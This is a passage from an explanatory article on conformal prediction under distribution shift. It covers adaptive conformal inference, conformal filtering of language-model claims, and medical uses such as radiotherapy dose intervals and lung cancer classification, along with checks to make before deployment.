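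A user rarely knows ε or the distances, so the bound is mostly a guide to choosing weights, and the experiments give a better idea of the likely benefit. Barber and colleagues used Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999 to predict the transfer of power between two states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases against a 90% target. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 89.0%, with intervals 7% wider. When the regression also favoured recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones, because the predictions had improved. On a shuffled copy of the data, which is exchangeable, all three versions covered 90% to 91%.

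Their other experiment addresses Candès's question about whether eastern counties are representative in a US election, and shows that they are not. With the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as training data, ordinary conformal prediction with linear regression covered only 74.3% of the other 1,957, against a 90% target. Barber and colleagues then gave more weight to eastern counties whose 2016 demographics resembled those of the county being predicted. This raised coverage to between 82% and 84%, depending on the version, still well short of the target.

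### When the true answers arrive afterwards

A forecaster who learns each true answer before making the next prediction can correct course without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, did this by replacing the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level that changes after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

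where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. They used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of α = 0.1, a miss moves the working level from 0.1 to 0.0955, which widens the next interval. Each hit moves it up by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from arithmetic. If the working level falls below 0, the method reports the whole number line, which can't miss, so the level goes back up. If it rises above 1, the method reports an empty set, which always misses, and the level comes down. No step is larger than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

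α(T+1) − α(1) = γ · (αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT shows that the miss rate differs from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT). With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T. The bound holds for any pattern in the data, but it is loose until T reaches the thousands. It is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

The 181 comes from the case where the intervals miss too seldom, which is less worrying. Since the level can't fall below −0.005, by the same equation the number of misses exceeds a tenth of T by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is at most 12.1%.

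Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model that they refitted each day to the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. The main results cover four stocks, which they picked because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With the fixed level, coverage for these stocks strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

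Coverage still depended on the choice of score. These results used the error divided by the predicted volatility, a ratio whose distribution is fairly stable over time. When the score was the error alone, even the adaptive method's coverage fluctuated much more.

### The election-night forecasts

On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, *The Washington Post* used conformalized quantile regression to predict vote totals by county. Lenny Bronner wrote up the model with John Cherian, who later worked with Gibbs and Candès on conditional guarantees. The method would have been valid if counties had finished counting in random order, but eastern counties report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones.

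Gibbs and Candès reran the core of the method on about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone from east to west and at random within each zone. Coverage, measured over windows of 300 counties, dropped sharply at the changes of time zone when the level was fixed, but stayed near 90% throughout when the level was adaptive. Barber and colleagues had not kept coverage that steady with their weights, but they had to predict all the western counties without seeing any western results.

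The replay was easier than a real election night. It left out the difference between urban and rural counties, and it revealed each county's result before the next prediction. A newsroom has to forecast all the outstanding counties at once, and results arrive in batches. Gibbs and Candès listed handling delayed and batched results as an open problem.

### Choosing the step size automatically

With a large γ, the method adapts quickly to a shift but the interval widths fluctuate, while with a small γ it hardly adapts. The best choice depends on how fast the data are changing, which the user doesn't know. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore ran eight copies of the method, with γ doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. Their procedure, DtACI, uses a weighted average of the eight working levels.

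After each true answer is revealed, the procedure scores every copy with a pinball loss, which depends on how far the copy's level was from the one that would have just included the answer. Copies with larger losses are given less weight. The procedure then shares a little of the total weight equally among all the copies, so one that has done badly for years can recover quickly when conditions change. Two tuning parameters remain, but a single setting worked across all the experiments.

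In simulations where the size of the shifts changed abruptly, DtACI adapted faster than a rival method that weights old and recent performance similarly. It did slightly worse when nothing changed. It also kept coverage close to 90% in forecasts of COVID-19 cases for four large urban counties, through several waves. But its long-run theorem is weaker, since Gibbs and Candès proved exact long-run coverage only for a version whose tuning parameters shrink to zero over time. They still recommend constant parameters, and found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice.

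Researchers are still working on faster adaptation. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) presents a method that revises its past predictions whenever new data arrive, so that all the residuals reflect the latest model. Its intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) instead tests for drift by checking whether coverage in blocks of recent cases has moved away from the target.

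### Can useless intervals meet the guarantee?

A forecaster with no skill could reach a long-run miss rate of 10% by reporting the whole number line nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The proof for adaptive conformal inference allows this behaviour, and relies on infinite and empty sets to keep the working level in range. Barber and Tibshirani describe the method's guarantee as weaker than the others because it holds only on average over the stream. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) compares the method with a truncated form of split conformal prediction that has the same long-run guarantee, so the guarantee alone is no reason to prefer either one.

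In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues made the related criticism that the working level might swing between too high and too low, with the errors cancelling out, without ever settling near the right value. They proposed a method that must have the correct miss rate separately for each threshold it uses, which rules out such cancellation. In Gibbs and Candès's tests, however, a modified version of that method adapted very little to shifts.

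Gibbs and Candès replied with a theorem and a check on real data. The theorem concerns the ideal level, the one that would give exactly 90% coverage at a given step. Over any window of m steps, the average squared gap between DtACI's level and the ideal one is of order

√(log m / m) + √(V / m),

where V is the total movement of the ideal level during the window. This does address the objection, since a level that swings wildly would have a large gap. But the result needs smoothness assumptions, so it is no longer fully distribution-free. The constants are also large. For a window of 500 steps, the length they used for tuning, the bound is too loose to be informative even if nothing shifts.

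The check on real data is more convincing. If the method only compensated for past errors, coverage would be too high on days with a low working level and too low on days with a high one. Gibbs and Candès grouped the stock-market days by working level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups, which is good evidence that the method does more than compensate for past errors on these four stocks. Users can run the same check on other data, and should also count the infinite and empty intervals.

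| Method | What it assumes | What the user needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Only the inputs shift | The likelihood ratio, or unlabelled new inputs to estimate it | Coverage of 1 − α in the new population, minus at most half the average weight error |
| Fixed weights | Nothing, but it helps only if heavily weighted cases resemble the new one | Weights chosen in advance | Coverage of 1 − α, minus a loss that is usually unknown |
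| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing | Each true answer before the next prediction, and a step size | A miss rate that approaches α over the whole stream |
| DtACI | Smoothness, for the local result | Each true answer before the next prediction | A working level near the ideal one over long windows if the shift is slow; exact long-run coverage only with shrinking parameters |

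## Use on language models and in medicine, and what to check first

The methods described so far produce a range of numbers or a list of labels. A free-text answer has no natural interval around it, and nobody can list every possible answer. One alternative is to sample several answers from the language model and report a set of them, chosen so that at least one is right at the target rate. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, point out that no such set can contain a correct answer if every sampled answer is wrong. If that happens for 150 of 1,000 calibration questions, the method cannot reach a miscoverage level below about 15%, however good the scores are. The reader also has to work out which answer in the set is correct.

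### Removing doubtful claims

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed keeping a single answer and deleting the doubtful parts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, built on their procedure:

1. Collect calibration prompts and the model's answers. Split each answer into separate claims and label each claim true or false.
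2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example how often it recurs when the model answers the same prompt again.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these thresholds and take the k-th smallest, with the same k as in split conformal prediction.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

The new answer ends up with no false claims exactly when its lowest safe threshold is no higher than the calibrated one. This happens with probability at least 1 − α, by the usual rank argument.

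The filter also removes many true claims. If an answer has true claims scoring 0.9 and 0.6 and a false one scoring 0.7, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes the true one scoring 0.6. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at the 90% level.

One of their two changes to the guarantee was to let the threshold depend on the topic, using the conditional method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, so that the guarantee holds within each group of prompts the user specifies. They tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The scores separated true claims from false ones poorly here, so the guarantee allowed up to three false claims per biography. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how many views the person's page had. With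 the topic-dependent threshold, it was close to the target throughout, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

The other change was to let the required probability vary from prompt to prompt. Cherian and colleagues used separate data to estimate the level at which the filter would still keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, and the user sees this level with the answer. For the shingles question the level was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole answer. The guarantee is that these levels are accurate, so of the answers with a stated level between 70% and 75%, a share in that same range should be free of false claims.

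The main test used about 4,300 medical questions from the MedLFQA benchmark. At a fixed 90% level, the filter kept 24% of claims with a simple score and 39% with a combination of four scores tuned to keep as many claims as possible. With adaptive levels, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, but the levels ranged from 50% to 85%. An answer therefore had a 15% to 50% chance of containing an unsupported claim, which is high for medical advice even if the reader knows the number.

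GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, so these shares are a poor guide to how much of a current model's answers the filter would keep. Users also have to recalibrate the filter for each new model. Candès acknowledges the same two grants here as in the work on adaptive conformal inference, so THEORINET probably supported this research too.

### What the 2026 follow-ups found

In the original procedure, an answer's threshold depends only on its most convincing false claim. MACI, the method in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses more of the information. It estimates the probability that each claim is true, sorts the claims from most to least probable, and multiplies the probabilities one by one until the product falls below a calibrated threshold. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.6 give products of 0.99,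 0.94 and 0.56, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps two claims. Each probability is a weighted average of estimates from three language models, and each group of prompts has its own threshold.

This table shows the share of claims kept at a 90% target. Coverage here means the share of answers left with no false claims.

| Dataset | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
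| MedLFQA (medical questions) | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 13% | 17%, but only 85% coverage | 15% |

MACI was much better on two datasets and hardly better on the third. Part of the gain comes from better scores, since MACI kept more claims with three scoring models than with one. The 2% also looks low next to the 24% that Cherian and colleagues kept on MedLFQA with a simple score, although their threshold varied by topic. Most of the answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so these results are about old models.

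Noh and colleagues consider adaptive levels unsuitable for high-stakes use. When they set the adaptive method to keep about as many biography claims as MACI, it kept 26% with 72% coverage, while MACI kept 28% with 90% coverage. The lower coverage doesn't violate the adaptive guarantee, which only requires the stated levels to be accurate, but MACI was the better filter on this dataset.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured how much coverage can vary between subjects when a single threshold is used for all of them. They had three small open models write about eight kinds of subject, with a coverage target of 80%. For Gemma 3 12B, coverage was 65% for artworks and 88% for films. Their method predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt and divides the scores by it before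 calibrating. Coverage was then between 78% and 81% for every subject, although the method was not given the subject labels. Calibrating separately for each subject came slightly closer to the target than their method did, and also closer than the method of Cherian and colleagues, whose coverage tended to be above the target.

In step-by-step reasoning, one mistake often spoils everything after it. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, therefore keep only the opening steps, up to the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. They choose the largest threshold for which

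(1 + number of calibration traces with an error in the kept steps) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration traces and α = 0.05, at most four may contain such an error. At this 5% risk, the method kept 97% of steps on arithmetic problems and 82% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accepting or rejecting whole traces at the same risk kept 96% and 78%. The gain is small, and on GSM8K it is within the statistical uncertainty.

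### Controlling other kinds of error

The calibration relies on the fact that loosening either filter can only raise the chance that a mistake gets through. Other error measures don't always behave this way. For example, if a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold adds answers and may raise or lower the share that are wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with such measures by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. Candès is one of the five authors, and the journal version followed in 2025. This is very probably the technique for limiting false detections that Candès presented at the joint meeting in 2021. It works as follows:

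1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit α.
3. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few errors if the null hypothesis were true.
4. Reject null hypotheses with a procedure that accounts for multiple tests, and keep the settings whose hypotheses it rejects.

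With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the method keeps has an error rate of at most α. The user can then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data. Unlike in split conformal prediction, the user also chooses δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky calibration set lets through a setting with a higher error rate. The data must be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

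Suppose a clinic wants at most 10% of a classifier's answers to be wrong, with δ = 0.1. It tests three confidence thresholds, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure.

| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong | p-value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 150 | 9 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 200 | 17 | 0.28 | No |

At 0.7, 8.5% of the answers were wrong, but 200 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%, so the clinic would use 0.8. It can compare each p-value with the full 0.1 because the order is fixed in advance. It can keep a bad setting only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

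The method can also control several error measures at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an image classifier to reject at most 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and to miss the right label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the procedure broke these limits about 10% of the time, which is what δ = 0.1 allows.

### Radiotherapy doses

Hospitals could use deep networks to speed up radiotherapy planning by predicting the dose for each part of the body. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) put intervals around these predictions for head-and-neck cancer. They used a public dataset of 340 patients, with 240 for training and validation. They randomly split the other 100 evenly between calibration and testing, and repeated the split 25 times with a 90% coverage target.

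A dose map has a value for every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel. Patients are plausibly exchangeable but voxels are not, so each patient has to contribute a single score. If the score is the patient's largest voxel error, the intervals contain the true dose in every voxel for 90% of patients. If it is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, the intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels for 90% of patients.

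| Score and calibration | Tumour target | Organs to spare | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 45.5 Gy | 56.1 Gy | 43.9 Gy |
| 90th percentile | 17.9 Gy | 17.9 Gy | 17.7 Gy |
| 90th percentile, each region separately | 8.6 Gy | 15.4 Gy | 19.2 Gy |
| The same, scaled by model uncertainty | 8.1 Gy | 14.6 Gy | 12.6 Gy |

The table gives typical interval widths in grays (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. All versions came within about a percentage point of the target on average. The network's mean error was only 2.5 Gy, so the intervals in the top row are far too wide to help a planner. The others are narrower mainly because their guarantee is weaker: it allows a tenth of the voxels to be wrong by any amount, even if they all lie in one sensitive spot.

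Fifty patients is also a small calibration set. *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* (2026) questions an often cited advantage of the method, that its theory holds for calibration sets of any size. With 50 independent patients and a 90% target, there is about an 11% chance that the long-run coverage is below 85%.

### Cancer subtypes

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUECAM, a wrapper for models that classify microscope slides of lung tumours. The main task is to distinguish two subtypes, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. TRUECAM screens out slides unlike those the model was trained for, removes ambiguous regions from the remaining slides, and then applies conformal prediction. If the prediction set contains both subtypes, the model abstains and leaves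 the case to a pathologist.

They trained the models on one public collection of 941 slides and tested them on another, with 1,306 slides. With an older image model, Inception-v3, and a 95% target, TRUECAM reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4, while abstaining on about 15. Newer models trained on large numbers of pathology slides made fewer errors to begin with and needed fewer abstentions. Conformal prediction accounts for only part of the improvement, because the other two components also made the classifier more accurate.

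### Checks before deployment

The first thing to check is whether the calibration cases resemble those the system will be used on. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the test slides with an equal number of out-of-scope slides and left out the screening step, coverage fell to 47.7% against a 95% target. This is about half the target, as expected if neither subtype was right for the added slides. Screening raised coverage to 93.1% but also rejected 13.1% of the valid slides.

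Less obvious differences between the calibration data and new data can also lower coverage. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. With an 80% target, coverage fell to between 65% and 77% in the three groups they examined, even though each group had its own threshold. Resampling the calibration questions to resemble the new ones brought coverage to between 75% and 84%.

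The next thing to check is who labelled the calibration data and how well, because a coverage guarantee means little if the labels are wrong. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo label its own medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had also written. An answer that passes their filter is therefore consistent with the reference but may not be true. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label claims and compared its labels with human judgement on 40 claims across eight subjects, which is a very small check. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.898. Most disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong, which makes a filter too strict.

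The developers should not have used the calibration cases to choose the score. Cheung and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantee, and Cherian and colleagues set aside 1,421 questions for tuning. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good scores on the same 100 calibration examples and keeps the one with the lowest cutoff. If the scores are independent, expected coverage falls from 90% to about 85%. Real scores tend to be correlated, so the loss is usually smaller. Tuning on separate data preserves average coverage, but it can still lower coverage for some cases. In a simulation by Cherian and colleagues, a score tuned only for short intervals had extremely poor coverage where the data were noisiest.

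Coverage figures are of little use without the size of the sets. The filters that Rubashevskii and colleagues tested met their 80% target but removed about 80% of the correct claims, leaving an average of fewer than five claims per answer. In one version of the radiotherapy method, Brodeur and colleagues scaled the intervals by model uncertainty. The typical interval for the organs that treatment should spare was 80 Gy wide, the entire range of possible doses, although the same scaling had helped with the weaker guarantee.

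Coverage by subgroup is worth asking for even if the average is exactly on target. On MedLFQA, Noh and colleagues found that the single-threshold filter had 80% coverage overall, but 84% for the questions least prone to false claims and only 73% for those most prone to them. A developer should report coverage and the number of test cases for each group, since coverage measured on 20 patients could easily be off by ten percentage points.

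Finally, prediction sets may not improve people's decisions. Li and colleagues mention in passing that they do, and there is some experimental support for this. In a preregistered randomised trial in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues reported more mixed results that year from a large online image-labelling experiment. For easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the model's top guess, and sometimes worse, but they had some advantage for images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. Neither experiment tested clinicians making diagnoses. The TRUECAM results come entirely from stored slides, and its developers say they have yet to study how pathologists would use or override its output and how that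 would affect patients.
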